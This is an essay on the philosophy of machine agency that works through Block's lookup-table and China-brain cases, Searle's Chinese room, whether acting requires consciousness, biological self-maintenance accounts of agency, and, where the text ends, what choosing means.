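Critics of functionalism often describe a system that matches a person in some respect yet seems to have no mind. If action requires beliefs and intentions, such a system is not an agent either, however well it does what the person does. Three well-known thought experiments of this kind each challenge a different grade of equivalence. The lookup-table machine matches a person's input–output mapping, the Chinese room matches a computer's program step by step, and the nation of China matches the causal organisation of a brain. Their inventors were asking mainly about intelligence, understanding and experience, so the results may differ for agency.

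### A conversation stored in advance

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation on any subject for an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in that time, then keep only the strings in which the second party always replies sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with A and prints that string's second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C, and prints its fourth sentence.

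The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of just 100 words is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

Most of these strings are gibberish, which the programmers would throw away, but too many would remain. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Even Basic English, which has 850 words, allows about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

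Block holds that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would say its intelligence was its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. He would also accept that Martians think, even if they do so by quite different processes from ours. He objects to the table because searching a list is far too simple a process to count as thinking.

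The same trick could in principle produce bodily behaviour. Sense organs can distinguish only so many stimuli, so the possible sequences of stimuli in a lifetime are finite, and programmers could list a response to each. The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes such a robot, called Blockhead. It is the twin of a man called Jones, and its chip stores what Jones would do in every possible situation for, say, 150 years.

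The chapter gives a reason for denying that Blockhead thinks, besides the strong intuition that it doesn't. Suppose Jones, a pilot, hears about fog at ten o'clock and decides to divert, then lowers the wheels for the new runway at twenty past. His decision helped to produce the state of mind in which he lowers them. Blockhead makes the same movements, but the entry for twenty past ten has been on its chip since the beginning. Earlier events determine only which entry comes up, not what it contains. This also seems a good reason to deny that Blockhead is an agent, because part of what an intention does is carry a decision forward into later thought and behaviour, and nothing in Blockhead does that.

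One can object that no such machine could exist. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. That reply works, but the objection still matters for real machines. Since nobody can build the table, a machine that copes with hours of open conversation, or with weather that nobody foresaw, must compute many of its responses rather than look them up. A wide match in behaviour is therefore good evidence of complex processing, even though the match and the processing are different things. A narrow match is much weaker evidence. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and fooled people in short conversations.

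Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. That would exclude the table, but as Block points out, accepting it means conceding that what happens inside a system matters. The alternative is to accept that Blockhead is intelligent and acts, as Pelczar's view of cognition implies. This is consistent, but it means giving up a distinction people draw all the time. According to *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, someone who takes every move from a chart prepared by experts can play good chess without being any good at chess. That player is still an agent, since she wants to win and chooses to consult the chart, whereas Blockhead contains no one who consults its table.

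### A man following a program

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program is enough for understanding, even one far more sophisticated than a lookup table. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this.

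Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass others out. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese or even know that he is answering questions. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. His argument applies more widely than Block's because the rulebook can contain any program, however sophisticated.

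The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook and his notes. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* compares this to an Apple Macintosh that runs Microsoft Windows by imitating another company's chip. The Macintosh operating system does all the calculations for both, but it can report only the menus in its own windows, not those in the Windows window. So something inside the man could understand Chinese even if he doesn't, and Searle's conclusion does not follow.

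Searle also objects that the only reason to believe in this second, Chinese-speaking system is that the answers are good. This is a fair point about a room that only exchanges text. The textbook chapter also concludes that such a system does not understand Chinese, because it can respond to the word for "book" but not to an actual book.

The robot reply proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs to supply what is missing. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know this, and the symbols would still be meaningless shapes to him. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. A man called Tex, in a laboratory in Dallas, is connected by radio to a robot that behaves like a Cantonese-speaking woman called Lin. When the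 robot enters Kowloon, Lin may well believe that she is entering Kowloon, though Tex may never have heard of the place.

The robot version of Searle's Chinese room is the most relevant to agency. The man inside acts, since he copies out symbols on purpose. He also moves the robot's arm, but not intentionally, much as the man in Davidson's example alerts a burglar by turning on a light. So if the robot's reaching for a hamburger is an action, it isn't the man's. Searle concludes that nobody intends it and that the robot simply moves because of its wiring and program.

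This conclusion seems hasty. Suppose the robot finds the restaurant shut, crosses the road and tries another. The man's intentions can't explain this, because he has none about restaurants. The explanation has to mention a state of the program that registers the closed door and another that keeps the robot looking for food. Searle grants that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with mental states until we learned how it worked, but holds that we would then have no need to. Yet learning that a man is shuffling symbols inside doesn't explain why the robot crossed the road. The example shows that the program's states explain some of what intentions would, though it doesn't prove that they are intentions. It also shows that the man's ignorance is no evidence that the program lacks them.

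Turing had already thought of a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the person need not know that chess exists. An opponent can still lose the game, but it would be odd to say that the person carrying out the program won it.

### A nation organised like a brain

Searle also considers a program that imitates each firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. He imagines the man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. Searle thinks that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the two together understands Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the neurons' firing but not the neurons' power to produce mental states.

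Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), made a similar challenge to functionalism itself. He first imagines a robot whose head is full of little men. They watch a bank of lights connected to its sense organs and a card that shows the system's current state. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads "G" and light 17 is on, then press button 191 and change the card to "M". Together, the men carry out a machine table that describes a person. Block then replaces them with a billion people in China, who communicate with the robot's body by radio and read the current state from satellites. For an hour, this system responds to its inputs as the person would, and it would have done the same for inputs it never received.

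In Block's nation, a single card gives the state of the whole system, so the nation doesn't have parts that correspond to the parts of a brain. Later versions give each citizen the job of one neuron, with telephone calls in place of nerve signals. Such a system would be organisationally equivalent to a brain in the strict sense, although China has too few people to match the number of neurons.

Block doubts that the nation has any mental states, especially experiences. It seems absurd that a billion people with radios could jointly be in pain when none of them is. Defenders of functionalism usually accept that this seems absurd and try to explain the intuition away. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* suggests that we miss the whole because we focus on the parts. An intelligent creature the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would also see only widely spaced objects exchanging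 simple signals, and would be wrong to conclude that there was no intelligence there. Block accepts that this changes one's intuition, but replies that a single little man could do the whole job, with no crowd to confuse us.

Paul and Patricia Churchland give another argument against the intuition. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their calculation that an adequate system would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ little men, far more than anyone can picture. This is a good reason to distrust what we imagine about a system of only a billion. The argument has less force against the version with one citizen per neuron, which would need only tens of billions.

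Putnam's condition that a creature in pain cannot have parts organised in the same way as itself would exclude the nation by definition. In Block's counterexample, tiny people in another part of the universe fly spaceships that behave exactly like our electrons and protons. A traveller who eats and breathes there for a few years comes to consist mostly of these ships. Her brain still works as it did, so she can surely still think and feel pain, even though her molecules now contain people.

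Block himself concedes a great deal that bears on agency. He thinks there is "good reason" to attribute attitudes such as belief to a system that fits every true theory of human psychology, even if little men carry out its operations. If one of them has put a sentence into storage, for example, we may be justified in saying that the whole system remembers what the sentence expresses. He sees no independent reason to attribute mental states to a system that merely fits common-sense platitudes about the mind. He also still has doubts about experience, arguing that two people might function alike while red looks to one as green looks to the other. But it is hard to see how they could function alike if one believed exactly what the other denied.

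Suppose the nation fits human psychology closely, and its robot body waves to a friend. On the causal theory of action, the wave is an action if the system's belief that the friend is there and its wish to greet her caused it in the right way, even if no citizen intended the wave. The citizens could all walk out and the robot would collapse, but this doesn't show that they are in charge, because a person also collapses if their neurons stop working. However, if some citizens broke the rules to make the robot hit someone, the blow would be their doing, and the nation would no longer match the person's organisation.

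### Simulated storms and real aeroplanes

Searle also objects more generally that simulating something doesn't produce it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us drenched, a simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of the chemistry of lactation to produce milk, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He does accept "weak AI", his term for using computers as tools to study the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares this to using them to study the weather.

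A flight simulator calculates lift and drag, moves the instruments and tilts the cabin, but it stays on the ground. An aeroplane is also artificial, but it really flies. A machine does the real thing if it produces the effect by which we identify that thing, however accurate or crude the machine is. Even a crude home-made aeroplane flies, which the most detailed simulator cannot do. A storm needs moving air and falling water, and flight needs air to hold something up. Multiplication needs only the right product, so a simulated calculator on a phone screen multiplies as well as a plastic one.

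Some cognitive work clearly resembles flight in this way. A proof can be valid, or a translation correct, whatever produced it. Searle would reply that the machine doesn't know what its symbols mean. A computer prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but in his view it doesn't know that "4" means 4. He may be right, and that would show that a machine can give a real answer without understanding it.

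Suppose engineers connect a program that simulates a pilot's responses to the controls of a real aircraft. When the program gives the command to turn, the aircraft turns. This works because a controller's job is to determine outputs from inputs, and a running program does that. A simulated storm can't be connected to the world in a comparable way. It could be made to switch on sprinklers, and people would get wet, but the water would come from the mains. A simulation can therefore have the outward side of agency, the power to change things, if it is suitably connected.

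It is less clear whether intention resembles flight or a storm. Searle thinks mental states depend on the brain's causal powers, as milk depends on the body's chemistry. The comparison is imperfect, because a liquid with a completely different composition isn't milk, whereas Searle allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have mental states. He also allows that people might one day build a machine with the right causal powers, so his argument doesn't rule out all artificial agents. But he doesn't explain which powers are the right ones, and without that explanation the comparison mostly restates his conclusion.

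Functionalists face their own problem of distinguishing a system that has a person's mental organisation from one that merely works with a description of it. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to move a robot as you would. When you do philosophy, the robot makes the same sounds and gestures. Block thinks it is computing the paths of particles to mimic you, not doing philosophy. In another case, a little man who speaks only Chinese sits in the robot with a manual of your psychology. Someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The man works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it.

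Block tests such cases by asking whether the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among ours. He thinks some systems run by little men would pass, though not this one. The test is useful for judging agency. One program might deduce from a file about a pilot that she would brake hard on a short runway. In another, a state that registers the short runway might combine with the goal of stopping to produce the braking. Both programs may brake at the same moment, but only in the second do the states have the roles of a belief and a desire about the runway. Chalmers and Harnad disagree about whether a computer can have this kind of causal organisation. If it can, an intention in a computer would be more like artificial flight, which is real flight, than like a simulated storm, which is not a real storm.

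### Must an agent be conscious?

The nation of China might have beliefs and desires but feel nothing. If so, whether it could act depends on whether agency requires consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the agent.

Searle later presented the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change, and that one can reject the link between understanding and consciousness. A program might understand without being conscious, or a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

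One argument for requiring consciousness starts from intentionality, the property of being about something. An intention to land, for example, is about landing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, people who dismiss the apparent intelligence of computers because computers lack feelings seem to assume that nothing can have intentionality without felt qualities. If that assumption were true, a system that felt nothing could not intend anything. But the assumption needs an argument, and Block's contrast between beliefs and colour experiences counts against it. So does his remark, in another essay, that the same motions may be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. His example suggests that the dancer's beliefs and desires make the motions a dance to get ants off. Someone with numb legs who saw the ants and danced to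 get them off would be doing the same thing.

Sleepwalkers provide a different argument. A sleepwalker may unlock a door and walk down the street, which takes a fair amount of coordination, but we hesitate to say that he acted, seemingly because he isn't conscious. Another reason may be that he fails to connect what he is doing with most of what he knows and wants. He may walk out into the snow in his pyjamas, for example. That is a functional failure, and a system that lacked feeling but had no such failure might not seem so different from an agent.

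The usual examples on the other side are not decisive either. A driver absorbed in conversation can change gear for a reason without noticing that she has done it. This shows that a particular action need not be conscious, but not that something with no experience at all could act, because the driver is awake and could turn her attention to the gears at any moment.

Perhaps the most persuasive argument that agency requires consciousness is that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. A heat-seeking missile that misses its target isn't disappointed. Searle regards talk of what such devices want or know as metaphor, which comes naturally because our tools serve our purposes. But even if nothing matters to the missile, a system without feeling might still be able to act. To correct its course, a system needs to detect an error and respond to it, and disappointment is only one way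 an error might have an effect. The argument gives a stronger reason to care about what happens to conscious agents than to make consciousness a condition of minimal agency.

Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats the functional and felt sides of agency separately. The functional side concerns how a system behaves, and Das proposes to monitor it with indicators that a group of researchers drew from functionalist theories of consciousness. The felt side includes the sense that an action is one's own, that one started it and will experience its effects. Das proposes to monitor this side with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Das assumes that AI systems will become conscious, so the paper is not evidence that they will, but it does show how far the two sides of agency can be separated.

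Das locates the sense of ownership mainly in creative thinking, when familiar methods have run out and someone has to find a new one. In 1935, the British physicist Arnold Wilkins was asked in a memo how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of five kilometres. He realised that the water stood for an enemy pilot's blood, and calculated that a death ray that could heat it this way was impossible. His superior then asked whether they could help with Britain's defence in some other way. Wilkins remembered hearing that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals, and proposed using radio waves to detect aircraft, which led to radar.

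Das accepts that a long enough search through related ideas could in principle produce the same change of plan, and that a computer could carry it out. But the search doesn't guarantee that the machine would feel it had thought of the idea itself. If a machine abandoned the death ray because its calculations failed, and went on to build a radar set, it would have changed its means because of what it had learned. Anyone who thinks all agency requires consciousness has to deny that the machine did this. That is hard to accept for minimal agency, though it is easier to believe that the machine would lack Wilkins's sense that the idea was his own.

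## Must an agent be alive or have goals of its own?

A heat-seeking missile corrects its course, but it feels nothing and people chose its target. Some biologists and philosophers think the second fact is the better reason to deny that the missile is an agent. In their view, an agent pursues goals of its own, and living things have such goals because they must keep themselves alive.

Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. This definition applies regardless of where the goals came from. A biologist could accept that a program fits the definition and still deny that the program is an agent in the sense that a bacterium is.

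### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They derive three conditions from this: an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must be an individual whether or not anybody groups its parts, as an organism is. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. They reason that otherwise each agent would need an observer to single it out, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must be individuals in their own right, but not that all must be, because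 a person could single out a robot without needing anybody to single out the person.

It is surprisingly hard to say what makes a system the source of its activity. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, yet gliding still seems to be something it does. Measuring which side influences the other more doesn't help much either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues instead ask which side changes the terms of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation:

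dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some interval T, where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the system and its environment influence each other. The equation for p, one of the conditions in Q, breaks the symmetry because the system alone changes p. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go over the edge, and gravity then pulls her down. A gliding bird tilts a wing, and the same wind carries it somewhere else. But an autopilot that moves a control surface seems to fit the equations just as well, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

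The requirement about norms excludes movements that come from the system but aren't actions. A norm in this sense is something a system can fail to meet. Finding food is a norm for a bacterium because the bacterium can fail to find it, but the law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet because the planet can't violate it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't governed by any norm of theirs.

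The table lists Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on five cases. It also applies their conditions to an autopilot, which they don't discuss. Each verdict concerns a single interaction, so a kitten could be an agent when it crawls towards its mother, even though it is not one when she warms it.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
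| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother is | Yes: it needs warmth | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autopilot holding an altitude | No: people assemble and repair it | Yes, in that it moves the controls | No: the pilot sets the altitude | No |

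### How an organism produces itself

Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to how an organism is organised. They describe an organism as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. Such a network is an agent when it changes its interaction with the environment in a way that helps keep some of these processes going.

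Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains this with a single free-living cell:

1. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, lipids and the building blocks of its genes.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes, and the membrane assembles, because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
3. The membrane and its transport proteins control what enters and leaves, which keeps the fluid's composition right.

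Metabolism in turn needs enzymes, which are folded proteins, so the cell can't do any of these things for long without the others. Biologists call this organisational closure, meaning that an organism's parts produce and maintain one another. Only the pattern of production is closed, as the organism must still take in food and energy and get rid of waste.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) presents a general theory of agency that builds on this idea. It describes closure in terms of constraints, relatively lasting structures that channel faster processes, as an enzyme channels a reaction. Every constraint in an organism eventually decays, so the organism must replace it before it fails. A candle flame, like an organism, depends on a flow of fuel, but it doesn't rebuild its wick.

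López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think closure alone makes something an agent. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy is the regeneration of one's own constraints.
- Goal-directedness is a bias towards states that keep the system going.
- Agency is adjusting one's dealings with the environment in the light of what may happen, using an internal organisation that the system itself maintains.
- Open-endedness is the ability to change what one can sense, do and treat as success.

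A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and López-Díaz and Gershenson reject the idea that every lineage progresses through them in a fixed order. Anticipation also doesn't have to involve thought. Jaeger counts the evolved mechanism by which a bacterium swims towards nutrients as a predictive model in a very broad sense.

One can test for closure by removing a part and seeing whether the system restores it. A pigeon that loses a flight feather grows another, while an airliner that loses an aileron needs a mechanic. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a "semantic closure index" for the parts that turn signals into useful effects, such as a bacterium's chemical receptors. They weight each part by how much the system's survival depends on it. The index is the weight of the working parts that the system itself maintains, divided by the total weight of all the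 parts. A bacterium should score close to 1 and an airliner should score 0, since people maintain the airliner's altimeter, computers and actuators.

A woman whose pacemaker carries a tenth of the total weight would score 0.9, but she would be no less of an agent than she was before the operation. Adding a ventilator and a dialysis machine would lower her score further, but she could still dictate a letter. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary and say that none is enough on its own. The example suggests the further problem that a system's ability to maintain itself and its ability to act don't rise and fall together.

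### What flying does for a bird

The biological view clearly distinguishes birds from aeroplanes. A swift catches insects and turns them into muscle and feathers, which it uses to catch more insects. If it flies badly, it may starve. Flying well is therefore good for the swift, whatever anyone else wants from it.

*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) argues that an account of an organism's norms must allow for degrees and for failure the organism can reverse. A swift that loses weight in a wet week is already doing badly, though it may recover. The paper also uses a model of a simple metabolism that can climb a chemical gradient to distinguish the processes that establish a norm from the behaviour that follows it. In the swift, metabolism establishes the need for food and hunting meets it.

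An aeroplane's purpose comes from its makers and users, as does that of a hammer or a thermostat. If the aeroplane burns too much fuel, the airline loses money. Flying badly may also cause a crash that ends the aeroplane's existence, but that doesn't make flying the aeroplane's own goal, just as rolling isn't the goal of a rock that rolls into a volcano and is destroyed. The swift differs in an important way because its flying helps to produce the wings it flies with.

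In a sense, an aeroplane's flying does this too, since its flights earn fares that pay mechanics to repair its wings. But this loop runs through the airline, so if anything here has organisational closure, it is the company with its staff and fleet. López-Díaz and Gershenson would want evidence of closure at that level before calling an institution an agent.

### Do algorithms only mimic agency?

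Jaeger applies the biological view to AI and concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer. A program may choose between tasks without supervision, but people supplied its instructions, objective, data and computing environment. It therefore always acts on somebody's behalf. Jaeger thinks this is also true of a language model, whose objective of completing text is very general but still comes from outside the model.

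Jaeger argues that putting the program in a robot wouldn't make the program an agent. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A robot's program interacts with the world only through sensors and motors that people designed and connected to it. In a cell, by contrast, the machinery that reads the genes is itself made by reading genes. To be comparable to a cell, a program would have to build its own hardware to its own specifications.

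Jaeger adds that a program doesn't have to spend energy to persist, since one can store it, erase it and reload it unharmed. The contrast with living things is weaker than it seems, because laboratories can freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. A working robot, which wears out and stops when its battery is empty, would also be a fairer comparison with a living bacterium. Unlike the bacterium, though, the robot doesn't make or repair its own parts.

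Programs can imitate self-production. Jaeger accepts that researchers have long been able to create self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. But such a pattern doesn't repair the computer it runs on, so simulating self-maintenance, like simulating flight, doesn't do the physical work.

Language models have weakened another part of Jaeger's argument. Jaeger says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms operate in a "small world", where the formalism has already defined every problem. Jaeger inferred that algorithms can't cope with ambiguity or use common sense. Language models now interpret vague requests, write and run code to meet them, and try something else when the result is poor. Jaeger could reply that they do all this within a formal world that people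 gave them. If so, the distinction no longer predicts what they will fail to do, and the case against their agency has to rest on goals and self-production.

### Goals that come from somewhere else

A bird doesn't choose to need food. Natural selection gave it the appetite and the means to satisfy it, so in one sense its goals also came from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they don't require an agent to choose its norms. They count a norm as the bird's own if the bird's organisation depends on meeting it. This condition concerns how the bird works now, so it would still be met if engineers had built the bird.

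Jaeger's argument is more exposed here, because it stresses that an algorithm's goals ultimately come from people. One might answer that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no purposes to impose. But breeders do have purposes. They have selected racing pigeons for generations for their speed in flying home, which is of more use to the breeder than to the pigeon. A pigeon that corrects for a crosswind on its way to the loft is surely still acting. Where a goal first came from therefore can't settle whether the creature that pursues it is an agent. (Training gives machines goals in yet another way, which raises separate questions about learning.)

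People also act on goals they adopt from others, as a taxi driver does with a passenger's destination. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this when they say that a person can internalise a social norm, act on it, and be affected by succeeding or failing. The driver also has goals of her own, such as earning a living, which explain why she accepts the passenger's. So acting on adopted goals is compatible with the view that an agent must have at least some goals of its own.

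The claim that a system with only borrowed goals cannot act at all is harder to justify. An autopilot's target altitude is a physical setting inside the device, not just an observer's interpretation, and changing it changes what the device does. To be guided by a goal, a system needs some state that sets a standard and affects its behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the system must also benefit from meeting the standard, because otherwise success and failure exist only for the observer. This is a good reason to deny that an autopilot has interests, but a weaker reason to deny that it pursues a goal.

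Actions that harm the agent are also a problem for the view that norms come from an individual's own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker knowingly damages her body. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefit to offspring and relatives, but then the norm no longer comes from the individual's own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues are more flexible, arguing that habits and psychological coherence can sustain themselves much as a metabolism does. The hunger striker may be preserving her commitments at the expense of her body. But if a self-sustaining habit can be the source of norms, an agent might not need a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and suggest using robots to explore it.

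### Living things that hardly seem to act

Some living things are poor candidates for agency, at least much of the time. A dormant seed is alive, but it is hard to name anything it is doing. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency when conditions require an organism to regulate its interactions, and that even pumping ions across a membrane can be enough. On this view, a human body would contain an enormous number of minimal agents. This is odd but not contradictory, because minimal agency involves no thought.

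López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation, which excludes more cases. They classify synthetic vesicles, tiny compartments that grow and reproduce, as neither cells nor full agents. A virus outside its host can't regenerate the constraints it needs to continue, so it isn't even autonomous. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that coordinates its behaviour without nerves, is a better candidate. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose testing whether its internal rhythms predict its next movement better than present stimuli do, and whether disturbing those rhythms spoils its ability to adapt.

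Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, set a condition for agency that doesn't mention life. They distinguish systems that merely react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. Only systems of the last kind can be agents, though not all of them are. Simple animal reflexes and basic thermostats are both in the lowest class. By this standard, a response doesn't show agency just because a living thing makes it, and a machine that keeps adapting its own rules could meet the condition.

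### Life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects mind with life, but his thesis is about consciousness, not agency. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls a form of biological naturalism. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

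Even if Seth is right, his view rules out machine agents only if agents must be conscious. That assumption is doubtful for minimal agency. A bacterium is the standard example of a minimal agent in the biological literature, and those who use the example don't claim that bacteria are conscious. Jaeger says that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention.

In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung argues against a biological requirement for consciousness. He treats consciousness as a natural kind, an underlying property that explains why certain observable features occur together. Researchers revise their description of such a property as they learn more. Dung argues that we can already foresee developments that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to some non-biological systems, and concludes that the laws of nature allow non-biological creatures, including conventional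 silicon-based AI, to be conscious. This claim is about what is possible, so it is compatible with Seth's doubts about the systems companies are building now. The argument also relies on a forecast of what future evidence would support, and a biological naturalist may not share that forecast.

Other replies question how much of the argument is specific to life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner notes that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set firm limits on what consciousness could be made of. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel argues that when two beings learn, talk, cooperate and plan with similar sophistication, the burden of proof is on the biological naturalist.

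Kleiner's point applies quite directly to agency. Organisational closure is a pattern of production and repair, defined without reference to carbon or cells. Requiring it for agency therefore need not conflict with functionalism in a broad sense. Under this requirement, a machine must also match an organism in how it keeps itself in existence.

### A robot that maintains itself

Suppose engineers build a delivery robot in stages. At first it can return to a charger when its battery is low, as robot vacuum cleaners do. Then it learns to find its own fuel. Finally, it gets a workshop where it can make replacements for all its parts and for the workshop's own tools and computers. The finished robot would produce and maintain the parts that produce it, and its deliveries might pay for the raw materials.

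Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a robot as an agent, because they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their own theory "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". They argue that a trained language model is not autonomous by itself, since it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, power supply or sensors. It could become part of a larger system that does, but then the candidate for agency would be the whole system.

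Jaeger is more restrictive and denies that any algorithm on the present kind of computer can be an agent, even inside a robot. A machine that made its own hardware would need a different computing architecture and much more adaptable materials, and Jaeger doesn't expect either soon. Jaeger doesn't reject everything artificial, though, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Researchers have already built xenobots, small machines made of living cells, but López-Díaz and Gershenson leave open whether these have the organisation that agency requires.

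The biological objection would therefore rule out agency in existing machines, and in Jaeger's case in a whole type of computer, but not in all possible machines. Even for existing machines, it holds only if action requires self-maintenance.

A second delivery robot might run the same program as the first but rely on a mechanic for repairs. If a fallen tree blocks the road, both robots will compare two detours and take the shorter one. It is hard to believe that only one of them would be acting. If the second robot became able to repair itself, it would still choose detours in the same way. A defender of the biological view can say that a delay is bad for the self-maintaining robot because it wastes fuel the robot needs to keep itself going. That is a real difference, and it may give that robot very basic interests. But both robots predict where each road will lead and steer accordingly,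 which seems to be enough for minimal agency.

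## Does agency require choice, and can a machine choose?

A robot that compares two detours and takes the shorter one seems to act, but one could object that it never had a choice, because its program and map determined its route. A similar thought lies behind a common contrast between birds and aeroplanes. Whether a gull takes off from a harbour wall or stays there seems to be up to the gull. An airliner takes off when its crew make it go fast enough, and it can't decide to stay on the runway.

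The state of the gull's nervous system may determine what it does just as fully as the program determines the robot's route, so the contrast between them is less clear than it seems. Whether they differ depends on what "choosing" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four things called choice

The least demanding sense of choice is selection, which means producing one of several possible outputs. A thermostat selects between on and off, and a roulette wheel selects a number. Almost every machine does this, so selection can't be what the gull has and the airliner lacks.

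A system may also weigh its options by their expected results. Suppose a delivery robot can take a back road, which always takes 37 minutes, or a main road, which takes 30 minutes but has a one-in-five chance of a jam that makes it 80. The expected time on the main road is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 minutes, so the robot takes the back road. If it learned that jams happen only one time in ten, the expected time would fall to 35 minutes and it would switch. Several functional accounts of agency require something like this.

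Many philosophers think that a person who chooses must not only weigh options but also have been able to do otherwise, perhaps even with the same beliefs and goals. This requirement seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later.

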